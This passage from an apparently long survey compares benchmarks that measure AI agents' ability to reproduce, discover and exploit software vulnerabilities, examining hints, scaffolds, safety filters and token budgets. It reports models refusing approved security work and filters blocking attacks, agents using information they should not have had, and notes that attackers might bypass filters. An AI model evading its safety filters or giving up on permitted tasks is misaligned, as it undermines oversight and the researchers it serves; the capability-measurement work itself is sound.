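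*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In the zero-day setting, agents received the application's address and a list of eight acceptable goals, such as logging in as the administrator. In the one-day setting, they also received the flaw's description from the US National Vulnerability Database. They did not receive the source code in either setting, so agents in the zero-day setting had much less information than agents at CyberGym's level 0, who have the source.

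It is unclear how much the descriptions helped. In their results, Zhu and colleagues report success rates of up to 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but their introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists published scores of 10.0% for zero-day and 12.5% for one-day, apparently with five attempts. Depending on which figures are right, the descriptions either roughly doubled the success rate or added one success in 40 tasks.

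One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the description. An attack counted as a success no matter which flaw the agent used, and AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll system, for example, the official description pointed to the page listing payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through the login form. When any flaw counts, a description can lower an agent's score by steering it towards a harder one.

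The benchmark's maintainers have since changed its success check, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. In version 2.1.0, the agent must run code on the server to prove an attack, and uploading a file is no longer enough.

### CyberGym's four levels

In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on the same bugs at every level of CyberGym:

| Level | What the agent gains | Success rate | Compared with previous level |
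|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code before the patch | 3.5% | – |
| 1 | Text description | 9.4% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | Crash report from a working PoC | 13.1% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | Patch and patched source code | 17.1% | 1.3 times |

The description made the largest difference. Even with the patch, GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce 83% of the bugs, and its level 1 results suggest that it often failed because it couldn't build an input that triggered the bug. At that level, it reproduced 43.5% of the bugs whose known proof of concept (PoC) was shorter than 10 bytes, but no more than 6.4% in any group with PoCs of 100 bytes or more.

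GPT-4.1's 3.5% at level 0 counts only the original bug, so it excludes any other bugs the agent found. At that level the agent may look for any flaw, and its instructions tell it to stop once the program crashes. An agent that stops after finding a different bug scores nothing.

The descriptions at level 1 are probably more useful than many public notices. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them by rephrasing the message that developers attached to each patch, leaving out how the bug was fixed. They also dropped bugs whose messages gave too little detail. The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but nearly all of those the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to reproduce the bug.

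Anthropic and other AI companies cite CyberGym in reports on their models. A score quoted without a level normally refers to level 1, which measures how well a model reproduces known vulnerabilities, not how well it discovers them.

Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym scores are nevertheless a reliable guide to how well models find new vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without vulnerability descriptions. GPT-5, which had scored higher at level 1 of CyberGym, found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 found seven. But two models can be ranked in only two ways, so this agreement is weak evidence. GPT-4.1 was also the only model they ran at all four levels, so their results don't show whether stronger models gain more or less from each hint.

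### Newer models without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under conditions close to level 0. Agents received the source code and the tools to build the program, but no description of the bug. They had to trigger a bug and write a patch that stopped the crash without failing the project's tests. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

Any bug counted towards the main score. Shi and colleagues then checked whether the agent's patch also stopped the original PoC, which would suggest that the agent had found the intended bug.

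| Model | Tasks | Any bug | Intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 37.9% | 15.7% |

On the 615 tasks, the two measures rank the three models in opposite orders, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the 920 tasks, the order stays the same, but GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks from 22 points to less than 2 if only the intended bug counts.

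The "any bug" score measures discovery better, since an attacker looking for a way in has no reason to prefer the bug the benchmark's designers chose. But it also depends on how many easy bugs the old versions of these programs contain. The "intended bug" score holds the target constant, though it counts other real finds as failures.

GPT-5.4's score on intended bugs is more than six times GPT-4.1's 3.5% at level 0, even though GPT-5.4 also had to write a working patch. The bugs, tools and budgets also differed, so the newer model may not account for the whole increase. It is also unclear what information the agents had. Shi and colleagues describe agents in typical successful runs taking keywords from a vulnerability description, which agents in this test should not have had.

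### Graded hints in BountyBench

Some companies pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting vulnerabilities. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) built tests from 40 reports that earned bounties of $10 to $30,485, covering 25 systems. Agents had the source code, access to any running servers, user logins where relevant and up to three attempts.

The basic Detect task gives the agent no hint about the bug. Zhang and colleagues then added the class of weakness, next the title of the bounty report and finally the full report. One bug resembles the dental clinic's invoice flaw. An agent given its class learns that users can get around access rules by changing an identifier. An agent also given the report's title learns that the flaw lets someone delete any organisation's project, and one given the full report learns how to do so.

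Agents generally did better with more information, and the differences between their scores grew. Without a hint, OpenAI's Codex agent with the model o3 ranked first, succeeding on 12.5% of tasks. With the full report, it succeeded on 47.5% and ranked fourth of eight. A simpler agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 5.0% to 67.5%, the highest score, and the same design with GPT-4.1 went from zero to 55.0%.

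This is weak evidence that hints help some agents more than others. Without a hint, Codex led by five successes to two, and most agents had too few successes for the test to distinguish between them.

The full report also came with a different success check. In the Detect task, an attack succeeded if it worked on the current version of the system and failed on at least one patched version, so the agent could exploit any known bug in the current version. With the full report, the agent had to achieve a specific result, such as deleting a particular project. It also received any details it needed, such as the project's ID, and the program that would check its attack. The rise in scores therefore can't be credited to the report alone.

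Telling the eight agents only the class of weakness still raised the total rewards for the bugs they detected from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues point out that fewer than 1,000 such classes exist, so an agent could try them one by one. A tester with a large enough budget could therefore make up for a missing hint, if a reliable check could pick out the successful attempt.

### When the agent exploits a different bug

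*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a description of the bug and a working proof of concept, but not the patch. Its 898 tasks cover 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers switched off standard defences in the main test.

Capturing the flag proves that the agent ran code it should not have been able to run, but the agent may have used a different bug from the one it was given. The researchers therefore had AI judges read the record of each run that captured a flag and decide whether the agent had used the given bug.

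| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on both measures, by 8% in flags and by 31% in successes through the intended bug. Reporting only flags would make the two look almost equal. At the bottom of the table, the order of GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 depends on the measure, but this may be luck because there are so few successes.

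Ranking models by flags shows how often each can break into a program when it starts with one known bug and may use others. This helps someone estimate what an attacker could do. A developer deciding how urgently to fix a particular flaw would learn more from ranking models by the intended bug, which shows how well each can exploit that flaw. Neither ranking measures discovery from scratch, since every agent started with a working trigger. Still, agents often came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one, and more rarely decided that the given one was unusable and searched for another.

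Two AI judges, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, usually scored each run, and people settled disagreements. But only the Claude judge scored runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In a check against human reviewers, that judge wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that had used an unrelated bug. If it made this mistake as often with Mythos Preview, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, too few to erase the lead over GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview also had a file of instructions that the other models lacked.

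The mix of targets also affects the ranking. Mythos Preview used the intended bug more often than GPT-5.5 in ordinary programs (107 to 71) and V8 (38 to 27), but GPT-5.5 did so more often in the Linux kernel (22 to 12). GPT-5.5 could have ranked first on a benchmark with more kernel bugs.

### Information that testers did not mean to give

Most benchmarks use public bugs, so a bug may be in the model's training data, or the agent may look it up online, as GPT-5.6-Sol did with the ownCloud flaw. An agent in a supposed zero-day test may therefore already have the answer.

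Fang and colleagues' agent could search the web, so it could have found published exploits or even the description they had withheld. ExploitGym blocked most internet access, allowing little more than software downloads, and told its judges to reject copies of known public exploits. Even without web access, however, a model can still use what it learned in training.

Researchers can look for the effect of training data by comparing bugs disclosed before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A model that relies on remembered bug reports should do worse on the newer bugs. Wang and colleagues made this comparison at CyberGym's level 1:

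| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

They found no statistically significant difference for any model, but the groups of newer bugs are too small to rule out a sizeable one. If GPT-4.1's true success rate were only half as high on bugs from after its cutoff, a comparison of this size would still miss the difference about half the time. Shi and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on older and newer bugs (19.4% and 18.8%), while GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

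Level 1 is also a poor test of whether memory helps, because the description already contains much of what the agent might remember. Memory should help more at level 0, where GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 newer bugs, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. That counts against a large effect, but with only five successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, used vulnerabilities with no public advisory or fix. They had privately reported some of these to developers who had not yet patched them. They built five test environments, four around flaws they had investigated and one around a protocol variant they had constructed. Average attack scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, ranged from 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.60 for Claude Opus 5.

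On 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws, three other systems succeeded in 77% to 96% of attacks. Heldt and colleagues warn that their study cannot separate the effect of disclosure from differences in task difficulty, systems and scoring, so the gap is not clear evidence that the systems remembered bug reports. Agents working on the public flaws also received crash diagnostics, and a flaw without a public write-up could still have appeared in a model's training data.

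Heldt and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Sol attacked these nonpublic targets more successfully when it had hints about where the flaw was in the source code. In seven matched pairs of runs, it scored higher with the hint in one, lower in two and the same in four. Seven pairs are too few to show that such hints are useless. GPT-6 Sol averaged only 0.12 across all its scored attacks, so it may often have been unable to build a working attack even when it knew where to look.

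## Experiments on tools, scaffolds and safety refusals

Two agents can have the same model, source code and description of a bug and still score differently, because their scaffolds give the model different tools and instructions. A safety filter can also stop an agent before it has tried anything.

A language model without tools can read code and guess at an input that might crash the program, but it would have to run the program to find out whether the guess worked. A debugger lets it pause the program and inspect memory, so it can tell how far a failed input got. A decompiler produces readable code when the model has only a binary, and search tools find every place where a large project uses a particular function. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds for long tasks summarise earlier steps or keep notes in files.

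### Naptime: tools or more attempts?

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which language models did poorly at finding memory flaws. Each model received the source code of a short program and had to reply with a single input, without writing out reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, considered this unrealistically hard. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave models a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic success check. Models could reason at length and take up to 16 steps.

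On tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, the top score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. Naptime also allowed up to 20 attempts, so the twentyfold rise didn't come from tools alone. Glazunov and Brand ran the original prompt 20 times as well, which makes it possible to separate the two changes for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
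|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Naptime accounts for 69 of the 98 points (70%) if we count it first and 80 (82%) if we count the extra attempts first. That share includes the effects of room to reason and feedback from earlier steps, as well as the tools. More attempts with the original prompt would probably not have matched Naptime, because every solution found that way earned only partial credit.

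The division is less clear on a second set of tests, in which the model had to crash a program. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer to these programs, which alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt from 0.12 to 0.26. With AddressSanitizer in place, either Naptime or 20 attempts raised the score to 0.32, and the two together raised it to 0.55. Most of that last gain came from combining the two changes, so it can't be credited to either one separately.

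Naptime also changed the order of the models on these tests. With one attempt each, GPT-4 Turbo led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.32 to 0.22. With 20 attempts, Gemini led by 0.58 to 0.55, too small a lead to mean much. These scores are from after Glazunov and Brand removed an easy crash that the benchmark's designers hadn't intended. Before that correction, GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 0.76.

A single sentence in the prompt could affect the score as much as the tools. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on the buffer overflow tests with Naptime and 20 attempts. When Glazunov and Brand told it to find and exploit a vulnerability, which the original prompt had not mentioned, it scored up to 0.72.

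### One model in four scaffolds

In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, with limits that kept the average cost near $2 per task. Two were general coding agents, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex, and two were built for hacking contests, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent.

| Scaffold | Success rate with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| EnIGMA | 7.2% |
| Codex | 7.4% |
| Cybench agent | 9.0% |
| OpenHands | 9.4% |
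| At least one of the four | 18.4% |

The four scaffolds had similar success rates but often solved different tasks. The share of tasks solved by at least one scaffold would have been 9.4% if they had all solved the same tasks, and about 29% if their successes had been unrelated. Of the tasks that at least one scaffold solved, each was solved by fewer than two on average, and OpenHands, the best scaffold, missed almost half.

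Results also vary between runs, so four runs in one scaffold would also have solved more tasks than one run. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* ("harness" means scaffold), Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) searched a single real program for flaws. Their best combination of model and scaffold found an average of 121 flaws per run but 160 over two runs. Some of the difference between 9.4% and 18.4% may therefore be due to luck rather than the scaffolds.

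When a model solves different tasks in different scaffolds, a ranking from a single scaffold is less reliable, especially for closely matched models. A model may fail a task in OpenHands that it could solve in another scaffold, and some models may lose more tasks this way than others. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 7.8% in OpenHands, which is lower than GPT-4.1 in the same scaffold but higher than GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA or Codex. A comparison of scores from different publications could therefore put either model first, depending on which scaffold was used for GPT-4.1.

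### Better prompts help some models more

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether some models depend more on their scaffold than others. They gave four models a minimal prompt, a carefully engineered one that listed types of vulnerability and warned about false alarms, and the engineered prompt with a map of which functions call which. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs:

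| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Their main comparison is between the minimal prompt and the engineered prompt with the map. After weighting flaws by severity, they found a gain of 86% for Gemma, the weakest model, and only 2% for GPT-5.5. Little of the improvement came from the map, since adding it to the engineered prompt helped only Gemma, and the other three models found fewer flaws.

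GPT-5.5 leads Composer with the minimal prompt but trails it with the engineered one. Two runs are too few to establish that reversal, since a model's yield with the minimal prompt could change by a third between runs. GLM's rise from 30.5 to 71.5 is harder to attribute to such variation, but its runs with the engineered prompt cost about five times as much, so they may have involved more work as well as better instructions.

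### Specialist tools for Windows programs

Lee, Kim and Zhang's study of Windows services separates tools from scaffold most clearly. They built a specialist agent called SLYP and compared it with two general coding agents running the same models, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to prove 40 known flaws by writing programs that crashed the affected service.

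SLYP proved 23 with GPT-5.4 and 27 with Opus 4.6, while the general agents proved none. By default, however, the general agents could read decompiled code but had no way to compile an attack and run it on the Windows machine. Lee and colleagues then gave them SLYP's tools:

| Agent and tools | Proved with GPT-5.4 | Proved with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General agent, default tools | 0 | 0 |
| General agent, plus a tool that runs attacks and reports crashes | 13 | 13 |
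| General agent, all of SLYP's tools | 22 | 26 |
| SLYP without its specialist tools | 2 | 1 |
| SLYP with all its tools | 23 | 27 |

With equal tools, SLYP's lead shrinks to one flaw for each model, which could easily be luck, so the tools account for nearly all of the original gap. The remaining tools included more debugging functions and a source of information on how to start each Windows service and call its functions, which is hard to recover from the program itself.

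Tools mattered less for finding the flaws than for exploiting them, because a model can spot a suspicious function by reading the code but needs feedback to get an attack working. With SLYP's tools, Codex went from finding 61 of the 64 vulnerable functions to finding all of them, and Claude Code went from 49 to 62.

Strong models can sometimes work around a missing tool. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the researchers forgot to start the decompiler. The agent fell back on a basic program that lists machine instructions and still found problems in an Apple driver. This is an anecdote from an experience report, so it doesn't show how much the decompiler would have helped.

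### Agents against a conventional analyser

Tal, Liu and colleagues, who all work for Snyk, compared AI agents with the company's static analysis tool, Snyk Code, in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (October 2026). They used 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications and counted a find only if it gave the right locations to within two lines.

Snyk Code found 89 vulnerabilities and Claude Code's security review, running Claude Opus 5, found 85. Together they found 101. Of the 28 that only one tool found, Snyk Code found 16 and Claude Code found 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those that only Snyk Code found were mostly within single files, while more than half of those that only Claude Code found involved data passing between files.

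The order reversed when Tal and colleagues changed the agent's instructions. Claude Code's built-in review prompt tells the model to ignore one class of vulnerability and to report two others only when extremely confident. In a supplementary run on 19 of the applications, they replaced it with a general audit prompt. The agent then found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities, and Snyk Code found 87. In the three restricted classes, the agent found 16 of 20 vulnerabilities, up from 9, while its results elsewhere barely changed, so its low score in those classes had been largely due to the built-in prompt.

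An agent does not always benefit from a good tool. In another test, Tal and colleagues required Opus 5 to run Snyk Code and gave it the results. Opus 5 reported 80 of the vulnerabilities, fewer than Snyk Code had found alone, and its average score was about the same as without the tool. The restrictive review prompt may have led it to discard some of the tool's correct reports.

A scaffold can cap the score before the model runs. The scanner DeepSec first selects files by simple pattern matching, and it selected none of the relevant files for 52 of the 108 vulnerabilities.

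### Refusals and safety filters

Some agents fail because the model refuses a request or a safety filter blocks it. Developers train models to decline certain requests, while safety filters are separate software that blocks requests or replies. Companies switch off some filters for approved security researchers, but the model may still refuse.

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with and without OpenAI's default filters. It succeeded with the intended bug 120 times without the filters and never with them. The filters stopped it before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it didn't get past initial exploration.

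Filters can reverse a ranking without any change in ability. GLM-5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded on four tasks, which places it far below GPT-5.5 without filters but above GPT-5.5 with them.

GPT-5.5's score without filters helps estimate what approved researchers, or attackers who bypassed the filters, could do. Its score with filters shows what ordinary customers would get if they asked plainly. It doesn't show how well the filters work against disguised requests, because Wang and colleagues used only the standard prompt.

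In *MobileCybench*, Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though the researchers had Anthropic's approval for security work. The paper records no refusals in the available logs of the other three agents. Of the 66 runs with refusals, 11 still succeeded. Some agents had saved a working attack before refusing, and others continued after refusing.

The two Claude agents succeeded in 49 of 200 runs (24.5%), but in about 28% of the runs without a refusal. If they had succeeded equally often in the refused runs, their overall rate would have been about 28%, close to the 29.5% for the agents using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. This estimate is rough because refusals weren't random, so the refused runs may have been harder or easier than the rest. Without source code, for example, Opus 4.8 refused in 34.6% of runs that called for a malicious app and in only 4.3% of those that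 attacked a server.

Giving up early is harder to classify. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 often decided that a bug was impossible to exploit and stopped. It used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed and succeeded on about half as many tasks as the older Opus 4.6, which averaged 67 minutes. Poor judgement about which bugs are exploitable is a real weakness, but the model might have scored higher with a scaffold that prompted it to keep trying.

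### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

Researchers disagree about whether to test every model in the same scaffold or each in the one that suits it best. A shared scaffold gives every model the same tools and instructions, so differences in score are easier to attribute to the models. It also removes the advantage of a company that has put more work into its own scaffold. *Cochise* (2026), which describes an open scaffold for penetration testing, argues that researchers need one interface for models from different vendors.

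Running every model in the same scaffold can still be unfair to some of them. In CyberGym's common scaffold, OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 2.5%, partly because it kept stopping to ask for confirmation when no user was there to answer. In general programming, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is more than twice the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as progress between models.

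Testing each model in its best scaffold comes closer to what a capable attacker or defender could achieve, since neither has any reason to use a worse one. But nobody knows which scaffold is best, and testers may search harder on behalf of one model than another. In ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview received extra instructions. Vendors' scaffolds also carry their own policies, such as Claude Code's restrictive review prompt, and change often. *MobileCybench* ran Opus 4.8 in more than one version of Claude Code, and the model succeeded in 9 of 30 runs in the older version and 14 of 70 in the newer. That difference could be chance, but the scaffold version still varied between runs.

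The choice of scaffold may matter less in some settings. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another study of general programming, moved four models from a minimal scaffold to three fuller ones and found no improvement for any of them. The result stayed the same on 67% to 90% of tasks. One explanation, suggested by the Windows experiment, is that fuller scaffolds help most when they supply something essential that the simpler one lacks, such as a way to run an attack. If a minimal scaffold can already run code, a fuller one may add little.

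Using the same scaffold for every model is the better starting point for comparing models' skill at security work, provided it lets each one run code and keep working without a user. The best available scaffold, with filters off, is more informative about the danger a model poses. Testers who want to make both kinds of claim can run every model in several scaffolds, as Shi and colleagues did with some combinations in CyberGym-E2E. This also shows whether a ranking depends on the scaffold, but testing seven models in four scaffolds takes 28 sets of runs instead of seven.

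## Experiments on token and time budgets

An agent's score depends on its budget, even when the model, scaffold and information condition are fixed. In several recent experiments, researchers let agents run far past the usual limits and recorded when each success came, so they could calculate the score at any smaller limit.

### Reading a score at any budget

A cumulative success curve plots the share of attempts that have succeeded against the budget used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define it attempt by attempt. Let s_i equal 1 if attempt i eventually succeeds and 0 if it never does, and let κ_i be the number of tokens it has used when it first succeeds. With N attempts, the success rate at a budget of t tokens is

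S(t) = (1/N) · Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where the last term equals 1 if the success came within the budget and 0 otherwise. To read off a score, pick a budget on the horizontal axis and find the height of the curve there. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, and an ordinary benchmark score is one point on it.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. Five succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 million tokens. The other five never succeed and use up whatever budget they have. If a million tokens cost $1, the results are:

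| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10% | $10 | $10.00 |
| 4 million | 40% | $34 | $8.50 |
| 10 million | 40% | $70 | $17.50 |
| 20 million | 50% | $130 | $26.00 |
| 50 million | 50% | $280 | $56.00 |

A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would see no progress after 4 million and might conclude that the agent had reached its limit. With only ten attempts, the lack of progress is weak evidence for that conclusion.

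### Budgets 10 to 50 times the usual

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models from November 2025 and earlier ones on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds in which the model acts and its tools return results). Both summarised earlier steps so that long runs could continue.

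The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and older models benefited less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, so all of them would have counted as unsolved under the cap of 2.5 million tokens that AISI uses to measure time horizons.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The first 5.4-point gain would take 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while the same gain starting from 50 million tokens would take another 50 million. Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern when they gave fuzzers more computing power.

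AISI had enough data to show that larger budgets help, but too little to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's. In a separate experiment with simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and saw no plateau.

Weaker models may not benefit from a larger token budget. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two unnamed models in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, using Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking contests, and an easier set called Intercode. The models solved only about 10% and 8% of the Cybench tasks. Both stopped making noticeable gains before 1 million tokens.

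When Seah and colleagues doubled the cap of 2.5 million tokens per Cybench attempt, the score of one of their two models barely changed, even though it had used up all its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts under the original cap. The other model usually stopped without a solution long before reaching the cap. The number of attempts that run out of tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether the budget is too small. A better test is whether the success curve is still rising at the cap.

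### What a success costs

Individual long attempts are fairly cheap. With AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 on average for easier tasks and up to $20 for most hard ones, although a few tasks came close to $100. The expense comes from repetition, since at $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

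Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In the table above, this cost falls to $8.50 at 4 million tokens and then rises. With a very small budget, the tester pays for many attempts that stop just before they would have succeeded. With a very large one, most of the extra money goes to attempts that will never succeed. AISI and Irregular found the same dip on their harder tasks and suggest using it to choose a budget.

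The dip is a good guide to what is economical, but a budget chosen this way can understate what a model can do. In the example, a tester who stopped at the cheapest point would report a success rate of 40% instead of 50%. An attacker determined to break into one particular system might pay several times the minimum.

### Ten models on 71 hacking tasks

McFadyen and colleagues studied whether newer models gain more from large budgets. In their main experiment, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All the models used the same scaffold, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. The researchers then added data that AISI had already collected on hacking. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, had made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens.

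McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, but their threshold for improvement was low. They counted a model as improving if, over the last doubling from 25 to 50 million tokens, its success rate was rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two successes in that range were enough.

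Newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between release date and gain was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress between generations of models into three parts. The table gives their estimates for a hacking task of average difficulty, converted into the change from the oldest model to the newest:

| Part | What it measures | Change |
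|---|---|---|
| Reach | The chance that a model solves a task in at least two of its five attempts | Up 49 points |
| Efficiency | Output tokens needed for a success on the tasks within reach | Down about 75% |
| Reliability | Share of attempts that succeed on those tasks | Up 22 points |

Across all the benchmarks, they conclude that reach and reliability contributed more consistently to progress than efficiency did. But efficiency also improved a great deal on the hacking tasks, more than on any other benchmark.

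These parts of progress show up at different budgets. A model that needs fewer tokens for familiar tasks will score higher even under a tight cap. Gains in reach were largest on the harder tasks, and a tight cap can hide them if those tasks take many tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's finding that, across 78 hacking tasks, agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. A token cap therefore also limits how long a task an agent can complete.

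The hacking data came from a separate protocol in which models were told when they had succeeded. In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested models with and without such feedback, and it sometimes made a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Because the hacking data include no attempts without feedback, nobody can tell how much of the improvement in hacking depended on feedback.

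Feedback on whether an attack worked is realistic for some kinds of hacking, since an attacker who takes over a server can usually see that it succeeded. But someone searching source code for an unknown flaw may have no reliable way to tell a real bug from a false alarm, and so might gain less from a long run.

More tokens also help little when a test is far too hard or too easy for a model. McFadyen and colleagues included data from The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, capped at 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at the cap. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving at a low level, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, have since solved a simulated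 network much harder than The Last Ones in every completed run.

### Two models over six hours

ExploitGym provides the clearest example of a budget that helps one model more than another. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with a limit of six hours per task instead of the usual two. Opus 4.6 had roughly 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview gained quickly during the first hour and was still adding successes well after the second hour.

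The ratio of the two models' successes therefore depends on the time limit. In the main two-hour test, Mythos Preview had 157 successes and Opus 4.6 had 15, a ratio of about 10 to 1. Successful attempts took an average of 55 minutes for Mythos Preview and 18 minutes for Opus 4.6. A 30-minute limit would have produced a smaller ratio, because Opus 4.6 was nearly finished by then and Mythos Preview was not. A six-hour limit would produce a larger ratio.

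Opus 4.6's attempts in the two-hour test averaged 67 minutes, so its results did not level off simply because it stopped trying. The model that kept using up its tokens in Seah and colleagues' test leveled off in much the same way.

Mythos Preview's extra instructions may also have helped it use long runs better. Running Opus 4.6 with equivalent instructions would show how much they mattered.

The longer runs also solved tasks that no model had solved within two hours. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the seven models together solved 190 tasks in that time, and that adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Not all of the 49 extra tasks needed more time, because the six-hour runs also gave both models a second chance at every task.

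Wang and colleagues tested Mythos Preview with both two-hour and six-hour limits but GPT-5.5 with only the two-hour limit, so it is unclear how the longer limit would affect Mythos Preview's lead. In the two-hour test, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Comparing Mythos Preview's six-hour result with GPT-5.5's two-hour result would unfairly favor Mythos Preview.

### More reasoning in the same number of turns

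A model can also use a larger budget to think longer before each action. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues ran four models on the same 300 tasks with little or no reasoning, then with much more. Every attempt had a limit of 100 turns.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% | 14.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 points |
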